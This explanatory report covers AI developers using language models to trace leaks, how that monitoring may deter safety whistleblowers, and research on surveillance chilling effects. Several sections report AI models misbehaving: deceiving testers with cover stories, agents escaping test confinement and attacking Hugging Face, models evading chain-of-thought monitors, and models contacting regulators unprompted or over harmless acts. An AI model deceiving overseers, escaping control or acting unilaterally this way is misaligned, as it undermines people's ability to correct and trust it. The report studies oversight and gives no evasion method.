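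Some employees look for failures in the company's models. Suppose a researcher discovers that a new model deceives its testers, the finding reaches a newspaper, and the company uses the same model to look for the source. The model would then be helping to investigate the researcher who discovered its deception. Insiders told Mills that some advanced models had given testers false cover stories, and a model that misleads testers might also mislead a security team. There is no public evidence that any model has done so in a leak investigation.

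A developer could avoid this problem by using an older model whose faults it knows better. It could also use a competitor's model, though few companies would want to send their staff messages to a rival.

Neither change would deal with the instructions, which the company writes. It could ask for everyone who opened a certain file, which would identify people who had the opportunity to leak, then add "and who criticised the launch" to narrow the list to critics. Employees would see neither request. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a tool that summarises how teams use Claude. Anthropic bars customers from using it to ask about whistleblower reports or union activity, and they cannot switch the restriction off. A developer that built its own tool to find leakers could leave such a restriction out.

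Human investigators also have conflicts of interest. They may report to the executives whom a leaked story embarrassed, and an executive can tell them whom to suspect without writing anything down. A model's instructions are written down, so an auditor could check them later if the company kept them. This is an advantage over an ordinary investigation only if someone outside the security team is allowed to read them.

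### A convincing account of who leaked

Language models write fluent explanations whether or not the explanations are correct. If a developer asks a model who probably leaked a story, it might write that a researcher opened the results file on Tuesday, called the shorter testing schedule reckless on Wednesday, and had lunch out of the office on Thursday, the day before the article appeared. All of this could be true and she could still be innocent. In the earlier example of shortened tests, the strongest of the 12 suspects was probably innocent too.

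Detail makes such an account more persuasive, but each added claim gives it another way to be wrong. If it depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

People tend to trust fluent answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Participants overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers any better. The effect may be weaker in a leak investigation, because an investigator has more time and more at stake than someone judging quiz answers, but nobody has published a test of this.

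Heil reports that at one of the companies in Anthropic's study, an AI agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of measures, but managers did not take the scores seriously because a two-year-old model had produced them. A newer model that explained its conclusions in good prose might be harder to ignore.

Careful investigators also say when they have relied on AI. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, the outsiders who examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days of supervised access and warned that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. A security team that has to explain a leak to the chief executive might be less open about its use of AI and the errors that could result.

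A company could test an account by asking the model to write a separate case against each of the 12 people on the list. If several were about as convincing as the original account, the original would deserve no more weight than the access logs behind it. Without a check like this, a weak account can still do harm, because investigators need very little evidence to question someone, and the questioning may reveal a lawful report.

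### Worries typed into the company's assistant

An employee who isn't sure whether a test result is dangerous may well ask an AI assistant before she asks a person. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 staff, and found that they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues. The company's use of AI has since grown a great deal, and by August 2026 its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

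A conversation with an AI assistant can reveal far more than a message to a colleague. An employee might paste in a result that bothers her, explain why, name the manager who dismissed it and ask whether the law would protect her if she reported it. If the company kept and searched the conversation, it would have a nearly complete account of her concern, possibly weeks before she decided what to do.

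Employers can already read some of these conversations. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026 that the summarising tool was generally available. A manager with the right permissions picks a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the team's conversations and reports on the work, its cost and what got in the way. The tool hides names by default, but a viewer can reveal them if the organisation allows it, and the system logs that the viewer did. Anthropic says customers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

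Anthropic also tries to protect whistleblowers. If Claude identifies a conversation as involving a whistleblower report, the tool uses it only in aggregate figures and doesn't summarise it. Claude can easily recognise a draft letter to the Attorney General as part of a report, but it could miss an employee's question about whether 14 deceptive answers in 200 trials is a lot. That question looks like ordinary research, and Claude might summarise it for a manager who knows exactly why the employee is asking.

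The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. For personal conversations, Anthropic promises to leave out individual sessions and names as well as summaries, but the guide contains no promise to leave out sessions and names for whistleblower reports. If the tool listed a session without a summary, the missing summary could attract attention.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubted that hiding names would protect anyone, because others had used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of interviews that Anthropic had anonymised. In a small team, a one-paragraph summary may be enough to identify someone even without a language model. *Track your LLM Usage*, a guide from the workplace analytics company Worklytics, also describes a connection, separate from the reports, that lets a customer's security and legal teams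 audit chats and files.

All of this concerns Anthropic's customers. There is no public evidence that Anthropic runs these reports on its own staff, or that OpenAI's leak-finder searches employees' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI could probably extend its tool to those conversations without much work, because the records are on its own systems.

Cautious employees will keep their worries out of a work account, but they have worse alternatives than most people. A personal account with the same company's chatbot still stores the conversation on the employer's servers, and describing an unreleased model to a competitor's chatbot would be a leak. This matters because many of the insiders in Koch's survey doubted their own ability to judge a risk, and a model could help them check their reasoning or point them to the hotline. They are less likely to ask if they think their questions will be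 reported to security.

### Agents that nobody was watching

In the commentary described earlier, Koch, Turner and Scorah accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not itself. As part of their evidence, they say OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that OpenAI needed to test quickly to meet its release dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so the letter is not independent confirmation. The lawmakers added that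 OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered their earlier questions.

The newspaper had seen the emails, which makes its account fairly strong. In DT Next's version, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The two employees were not authorised to speak publicly, and a leak-tracing tool could easily have identified them because their names were on the emails.

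OpenAI had some monitoring in place. A security tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but OpenAI missed that and several other warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether the company ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, as press reports claimed. More monitoring would not have helped if nobody acted on what it found.

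In its August report on the incident, OpenAI said it planned better alerts and more chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The following month, its latest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found other unauthorised access that OpenAI had not detected. By the end of October, the company said its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the monitors knowing what the attack looked like. The replay also doesn't show how often they raise false alarms or whether they would catch a different kind of attack. Koch and his co-writers add that OpenAI itself says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor.

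The claim that OpenAI watched its staff more closely than its agents is hard to test because the company has not published how much it spends on monitoring each. Its monitoring of staff was not very effective if prosecutors are right that an engineer had been recording colleagues throughout September. DT Next reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems.

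Language models make it affordable for a developer to monitor both its staff and its AI agents, but people still have to follow up the alerts, and they are already short of time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If a security team can follow up only 20 alerts a day, each one about a staff message may displace one about an agent. Monitoring agents also does less harm to safety, because it does not discourage employees from reporting a danger unless the records include what the employees wrote.

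### What models do when they find wrongdoing

A model that reads everything may come across a crime or a hidden danger while looking for something else. Experiments on how models react began to attract attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report called a system card. Testers gave the model a role in an invented organisation, access to tools such as email, and evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one test it found that a drug company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial, and it tried to email regulators and the press without being asked.

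The testers had instructed the model to act boldly and follow its conscience, which most employers would not do. Anthropic said this kind of intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

Later experiments confirmed that the instructions matter. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and colleagues (2025) staged misconduct in various scenarios and counted how often models reported it to outsiders without permission. The rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions urged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the model had a detailed workflow. A model assigned to find leaks would probably have a detailed workflow, so it may be especially unlikely to report a danger it happens to find.

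Models can also report harmless conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, and tried it on 14 models. Some tried to report a company even for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggested that they were responding to familiar story patterns more than to actual harm.

In its January 2026 Constitution, Anthropic told Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgment was not good enough and mistakes could be serious. The experiments all used models that are now at least a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

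### Searching for danger instead of leakers

Even if a model never contacts outsiders, the company could use it to look for danger as well as leaks. For example, a model that finds everyone who read about a cancelled test could also look for tests that teams cancelled without approval. No developer has published a comparison of how well its monitors do the two jobs.

Finding danger is probably harder, because there is no published story to supply the facts to look for and researchers routinely argue about risks in their work. Take the earlier example of a company whose staff write 62.5 million messages a year. Suppose 50 of those messages reveal a serious hidden danger, and the model catches 40 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest. It would produce about 6,290 alerts a year, of which fewer than 1% would be real. But a few people could read them all, since that is only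 about 25 per working day. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a large developer could afford to run such a search.

Sending the alerts to people who already knew about the danger would be little use. OpenAI's executives, for example, knew that monitoring was poor because two employees had put it in writing. The alerts would have to go to someone who could overrule the managers involved, such as the board.

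A model that forwards employees' concerns to the board could also deter them from voicing those concerns. A researcher who wrote to a colleague that she was slightly worried about a result might find that the board had received her message, with her name on it, before she had checked the numbers. Some employees would welcome that, but others would stop writing such messages, leaving the model fewer warnings to find.

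## What studies show about surveillance, speech and reporting

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether monitoring stops staff at an AI developer from writing such messages. The closest evidence comes from studies of what people read and search for after learning that a government may be watching, how employees react to monitoring by an employer, and what makes witnesses of wrongdoing report it.

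### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. Millions of people learned this at about the same time, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after. A much smaller group, OpenAI's staff, learned something similar in February 2026, when the press reported that the company was using a language model to find leakers.

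*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examines whether people began avoiding sensitive subjects. Penney counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, choosing articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb", "jihad" and "Al Qaeda".

Average traffic to these articles was about 19% lower after June 2013. Because an average can hide a trend, Penney also fitted one line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. This showed an immediate fall of more than 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had drawn enormous numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. Traffic to the remaining 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures, then shrank by about 26,000 a month until the data ended.

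English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its traffic that June, which leaves about 10 percentage points that the general decline can't explain. Penney then compared the 30 articles that independent raters had found most sensitive with articles on related subjects that were unlikely to worry anyone. He repeated some of the comparisons, allowing for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last.

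| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Fall with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | 25% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and similar subjects | 19% | 7% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | – |

The comparison with the security articles is less clear than Penney suggests. He calls their 19% fall statistically insignificant, but his results give it a p-value of 0.01, which means that a fall so large would rarely happen by chance. The terrorism articles fell only about 7 points more than the security articles, or about 18 points more with the correction, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

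News can also change this kind of traffic much more than fear does. The Hamas article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, probably led people to read about terrorism and homemade bombs. Some of the fall in June may be that interest fading.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to follow 282 terms in eleven countries, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. Penney puts the fall in searches for sensitive terms at 5%. Marthews runs a privacy campaign group, but Tucker recalled in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that she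 had expected to find no effect.

According to Priceonomics, people inside and outside the United States cut back on searches that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent". People in other countries also cut back on embarrassing personal searches, but Americans did not. So Americans seem to have avoided what they thought the government would punish, not everything private. That fits the worry that an employee would leave the word "fraud" out of an email, though searching Google is very different from writing to a manager.

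Surveys show a similar pattern but rely on people's own accounts. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17% said they had changed how they used search engines. Respondents could easily report a change they had not made, and a "change" could mean anything from switching search engines to avoiding a subject altogether.

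These studies are good evidence that some people give up lawful activities when they learn that someone may be watching, but they are a poor guide to how many AI employees would keep quiet about a danger. Someone who decides not to read about dirty bombs gives up very little, whereas an employee who has seen a skipped test may care a great deal about it, which would make her harder to deter. She also has much more to lose, since few Wikipedia readers were in any real danger of punishment, and that would make her easier to deter. The 5% or 25% could therefore be too high or too low for her.

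Penney also notes that he couldn't tell whether people who stopped visiting Wikipedia read the same material elsewhere. Employees can similarly move a conversation from Slack to their private phones. If a company saw fewer messages raising concerns after it began monitoring, it would not know whether employees had stopped raising them or were doing so elsewhere.

### Voicing an unpopular opinion

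Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University came closer to studying workplace dissent when she examined whether surveillance strengthens the "spiral of silence". According to this theory, people who think most others disagree with them tend to keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer.

Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. She asked how willing they were to express an opinion about it and what they thought most other people believed. She also reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them online. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016), the effect of surveillance depends on whether a person accepts it as necessary. Most of the sample supported or tolerated surveillance, and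 these people became more willing to speak when they thought they were in the majority and less willing when they thought they were in the minority.

This result suggests that a company could monitor its staff without reducing how much they say overall. People who agreed with a launch might write more while the few who thought it reckless wrote less, and a count of messages would not show the drop in dissent.

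The study also raises the possibility that monitoring silences staff who accept it more than staff who resent it. The OpenAI employees who asked for tighter security might be among those most affected, since they would be more likely to see monitoring as justified. But the study can't establish this, because it measured what people said they would do about a Facebook post, the watcher was a government, and 255 people is a small sample for an effect that depends on a combination of surveillance, acceptance of it and the opinions of others.

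### Monitoring at work

Workplace research is relevant because it covers monitoring by employers, but most of it concerns monitoring meant to measure productivity. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people in total. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, which is weak.

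Siegel and colleagues (2022) pooled 70 samples and got the same two figures. They also found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more likely to do things that harm the employer, such as stealing or working slowly on purpose (0.09). Neither meta-analysis counted reports of wrongdoing, so even a large deterrent effect on whistleblowers might not show up in either.

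The link between monitoring and harmful behaviour is evidence against the idea that monitoring keeps staff honest, but it might exist only because employers monitor the people they already distrust. Thiel and colleagues (2023) tried to rule that out in *Stripped of Agency*. They first surveyed more than 100 employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to break rules. They then gave tasks to 200 people, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people told they were under surveillance cheated more.

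Thiel and colleagues think that people who feel watched hand over some responsibility for their behaviour to the watcher. The effect was weaker when employees felt that the organisation treated them fairly. If they are right, monitoring could reduce whistleblowing even among employees who aren't afraid, because those who feel less responsible for what happens would value speaking up less. Nobody seems to have tested this. Cheating on a small task is also weak evidence about stealing model weights, where the thief has far more to gain and the company would respond very differently.

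People react somewhat differently to monitoring by an algorithm than to monitoring by a human. In four experiments with about 1,200 people, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found that people felt less free under an algorithm and were more inclined to resist. In two experiments that asked people to come up with ideas, those judged by an algorithm also performed worse. But they complained about the surveillance more than people monitored by a human did, so the algorithm didn't silence them, at least on that subject. Telling people that the monitoring was there to help them improve, not to judge them, reduced the resentment, but a security team looking for leakers couldn't honestly say that.

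Ravid and colleagues likewise found that workers had better attitudes when employers were open about monitoring and kept it less invasive. This supports Darrell West's advice that companies tell staff what they monitor, although workers with a better attitude to their employer may not be more willing to report its wrongdoing.

### Decisions to report wrongdoing

Most research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do if they saw something wrong, because researchers can rarely watch anyone decide. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with nearly 19,000 people and compared studies of intentions with studies of actual reports. Features of the person, workplace or offence predicted intentions better than they predicted actual reports. If people in an experiment say that monitoring would stop them from reporting, the result could therefore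 overstate the effect of monitoring.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment appeals, surveyed federal employees about real cases in 1992 and 2010 and compared the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). In both years, about a third of the people who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals. That is lower than the 50% assumed in the earlier decision model, but still high enough to worry most people. Federal employees have stronger legal protection than staff at AI developers, but some who believed they had suffered reprisals may have been wrong about the reason.

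The board also asked what would influence a decision to report. Employees said saving lives mattered most, and they cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. People probably give flattering answers to such questions, but the result fits the AIWI survey mentioned earlier, in which every respondent doubted that a government would understand a report or act on it. If people are put off more by the belief that reporting is futile than by fear, a company could remove all its monitoring and gain few extra reports.

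AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes people who persisted in raising concerns. In all six of its cases with a named whistleblower, the person first tried to raise the concern internally. One of them, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla and was then subjected to surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he still has no job. He is the only one of the six whom AIWI describes as a target of surveillance. Because the surveillance came after his report, it could not have deterred him from making it, but it might have discouraged colleagues who heard about it from reporting concerns of their own.

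### Surveys of AI staff

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

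The figure is weak evidence about monitoring, because everyone in a meeting already knows who is speaking. The answers do suggest that people worry about punishment and lost equity, the other two terms in the decision model.

The 82% figure is hard to interpret, even as a measure of fear. Someone who once let an inflated accuracy claim pass counts the same as someone who hid a serious danger, and a person who kept quiet once may have spoken up 50 times. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. Also, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability work, which might mean that concern is widespread or that worried people were more likely to take part.

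AIWI has designed a survey that addresses the question more directly. With Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey, it is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they see, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised a report but had not posted results on its survey page.

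AIWI's survey shows how hard it is to study people who fear being watched. AIWI asks respondents to use a personal device on a private network, or to scan a code with their phone if they are at work, and says it collects no metadata. But to verify that respondents work at these companies, it recruits through trusted entry points, includes questions that only insiders could easily answer, and monitors "metadata on survey completion" for suspicious patterns. These statements may be compatible if AIWI means that it keeps nothing that could identify anyone, but the apparent contradiction might still discourage nervous employees from responding.

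The employees most afraid of monitoring are probably the least likely to answer AIWI's survey, which would make the fear look rarer than it is. Employees who are angry at their company may be more likely to answer, which would make the fear look more common than it is. AIWI can't tell which effect is larger without knowing something about the people who didn't answer.

Companies can make such research harder. Transformer reported that one AI company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to publish whistleblowing policies. Koch said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. The letter concerned the campaign, not a survey, but an organisation that needs employees to trust it with their answers can't easily risk a legal dispute with their employer.

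### Open dissent in 2026

However, AI staff criticised their industry in public throughout 2026, in larger numbers than ever before. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

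Signing the open letter took little courage, because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did other senior executives. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to the work. The letter shows that many staff were worried, but it is weak evidence that they felt free to contradict their employers.

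The petition that Jasmine Wang mentioned appears to be the same letter. If her estimate is right, about nine in ten staff did not sign it. Some will have disagreed with it or never seen it, and some may have been afraid to sign. The total doesn't show how many people were in each group.

In a letter earlier in the year, staff at Google and OpenAI supported limits on military use that Anthropic had refused to drop in a dispute with the US Defense Department. They could sign anonymously, and the organisers verified that all signatories were current employees. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half were anonymous. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, four of the five signatories who still worked at a frontier developer had stayed anonymous. Five people are too few for a useful comparison, and criticising your own company's agreements is probably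 riskier than backing a competitor against the government. But if fear of AI monitoring had spread quickly since 2024, one might have expected more than half of the later letter's signatories to hide their names.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He announced his departure on social media and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, he said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had added to his concern. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said.

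Other employees then spoke publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people told the newspaper that staff were also urging executives to pause development.

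"It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee reacted in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." If the employee was right, many staff shared this view in private, but it was barely visible outside the company until one of them quit. In that case, public silence before September was a poor measure of how worried staff were.

Their reasons for silence may have had little to do with monitoring, however. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said people had been scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". That is a fear for one's reputation, which people could have even at a company that didn't monitor them. The dozen or so employees who described the reaction also said that colleagues had discussed Coxon's posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. So some colleagues still felt able to talk on company systems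 seven months after the report about OpenAI's leak-finding tool. Others used encrypted chats, but that may simply be because friends from different companies can talk there.

All of these people expressed opinions and, like the signatories of the letter, revealed nothing confidential. An employee who knows that her team cancelled a test could also express opinions without telling anyone about the test.

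People have continued to pass on confidential information too. Mills had more than two dozen sources in November 2026 for her account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the leak-finding tool had not stopped everyone from speaking to reporters. Her sources were anonymous, which limits how others can use what they said. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, but a witness in a congressional hearing normally has to give a name.

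### Why missing reports are hard to count

Deterred reports are hard to study because they leave no record. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early account of the chilling effect, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", according to Penney. Another scholar, Daniel Solove, argues that the main evidence that somebody was deterred is usually her own word, and that accepting it would let anyone claim to have been deterred, but stronger evidence often doesn't exist.

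American courts have mostly refused to accept people's own claims that surveillance deters them from speaking. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilians, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. California's SB 53 tells courts to consider the chilling effect on colleagues, but judges will have little means of measuring it.

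Suppose a developer normally receives four serious safety reports a year, and monitoring halves the true rate. The next year it receives two. If reports arrive independently, a developer with an unchanged average of four would still receive two or fewer in about 24% of years, so the drop wouldn't show that anything had changed. Over five years, the total would fall from an expected 20 to about 10, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But by then the developer would have different models, staff and probably rules, which could also have affected reporting.

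The number of problems to report also changes. If staff reported 20 of 40 problems one year and 20 of 80 the next, the number of reports would stay the same while the share of problems reported fell from half to a quarter. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies and gave staff much more to report. A summer of such incidents could produce more warnings even if each employee had become more reluctant to give one, just as the fighting in Gaza sent readers to Wikipedia whatever they thought about surveillance.

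A high number of internal reports can be a good sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined more than a million internal reports at US public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. One explanation is that staff who trust a hotline use it, which lets managers fix problems early. If complaints at an AI developer fell by half after it began monitoring staff, the cause could therefore be fewer problems or less willingness to report them.

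AIWI's tally of anonymous disclosures also has a timing problem. Its 16 cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and one of them is the report about OpenAI's leak-finding tool. Almost all of the others came before the public knew about the tool, so they can't show whether people became more careful afterwards. AIWI chose its 22 published cases from more than 70 it had reviewed, and the tally leaves out everyone who decided against speaking.

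The same gap explains why visible dissent is a poor test of whether monitoring deters people. Suppose 200 employees know something worrying and 60 of them would warn an outsider if nobody were watching. If monitoring deters 40 of the 60, the public still hears from 20 insiders, some of whom give their names, and could easily conclude that staff speak freely. Those 20 cared most, had the least to lose or had already decided to leave, so almost nothing about the other 40 can be inferred from their behaviour.

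Researchers can just as easily overstate the effect of monitoring. The 140 who would have stayed silent anyway look the same as the 40 whom monitoring deterred. If all 180 told a survey that they were afraid, a researcher who blamed monitoring for their silence would overstate its effect more than fourfold. In the Movchan survey, 82% of the AI workers did report fear, though in a different form.

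## Leak investigations that reached people who raised safety concerns

Leak investigations sometimes reach people who were raising safety concerns. The clearest example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began monitoring five of its scientists in 2010. OpenAI's dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and of three safety researchers in October 2026 are disputed. No published account of these cases mentions the use of a language model to search, so they are better evidence of how employers run leak investigations than of what AI adds to them.

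### The article about Astra

OpenAI's 2026 inquiry followed months of argument about how its models reason. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and safety researchers can read it. A 2025 paper co-led by Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak called this a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and urged companies to preserve it. Both later joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang also co-wrote the paper.

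In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. In the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni said he had discussed the new proposal with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

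Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt because OpenAI had let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. They wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted app Signal. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

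On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. If the article was broadly right, somebody had disclosed one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. Balesni and Korbak had been warning their colleagues about the same subject.

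### From the article to personal phones

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) dates the dismissals to 1 October.

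The investigators' theory seems to have had two steps: an employee told Greenblatt a secret, and Greenblatt told a reporter. Greenblatt denies the second step and the researchers deny the first. Even if Greenblatt was the source, he could have learned about the design from someone else. Because the theory requires both uncertain steps, it is less likely to be true than either step alone. For illustration, if there was a 40% chance that he was the source and, if so, a 50% chance that he had learned the secret from one of these three people, the chance that any of them had supplied the story would be only 20%.

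The deleted messages made the theory hard to test. A security officer may see them as missing evidence, but Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. An innocent employee who deletes her chats loses anything in them that might have cleared her. If she keeps them, an investigator may read everything else she told an outsider, including a lawful warning.

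### Three employees and three reasons

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing. The table combines their accounts in KJZZ, Hindustan Times and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports being given | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
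| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Wang said the executive's inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once and again asked the IT team to remove her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

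On 8 October the three fired safety researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board and safety oversight groups. They denied giving The Information its story. They also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety staff talk freely with outside researchers.

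The letter also said that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time". This defence leaves open the possibility that the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI adopted later or had never written down. If so, the company and the researchers could sincerely disagree about whether the researchers had broken the rules.

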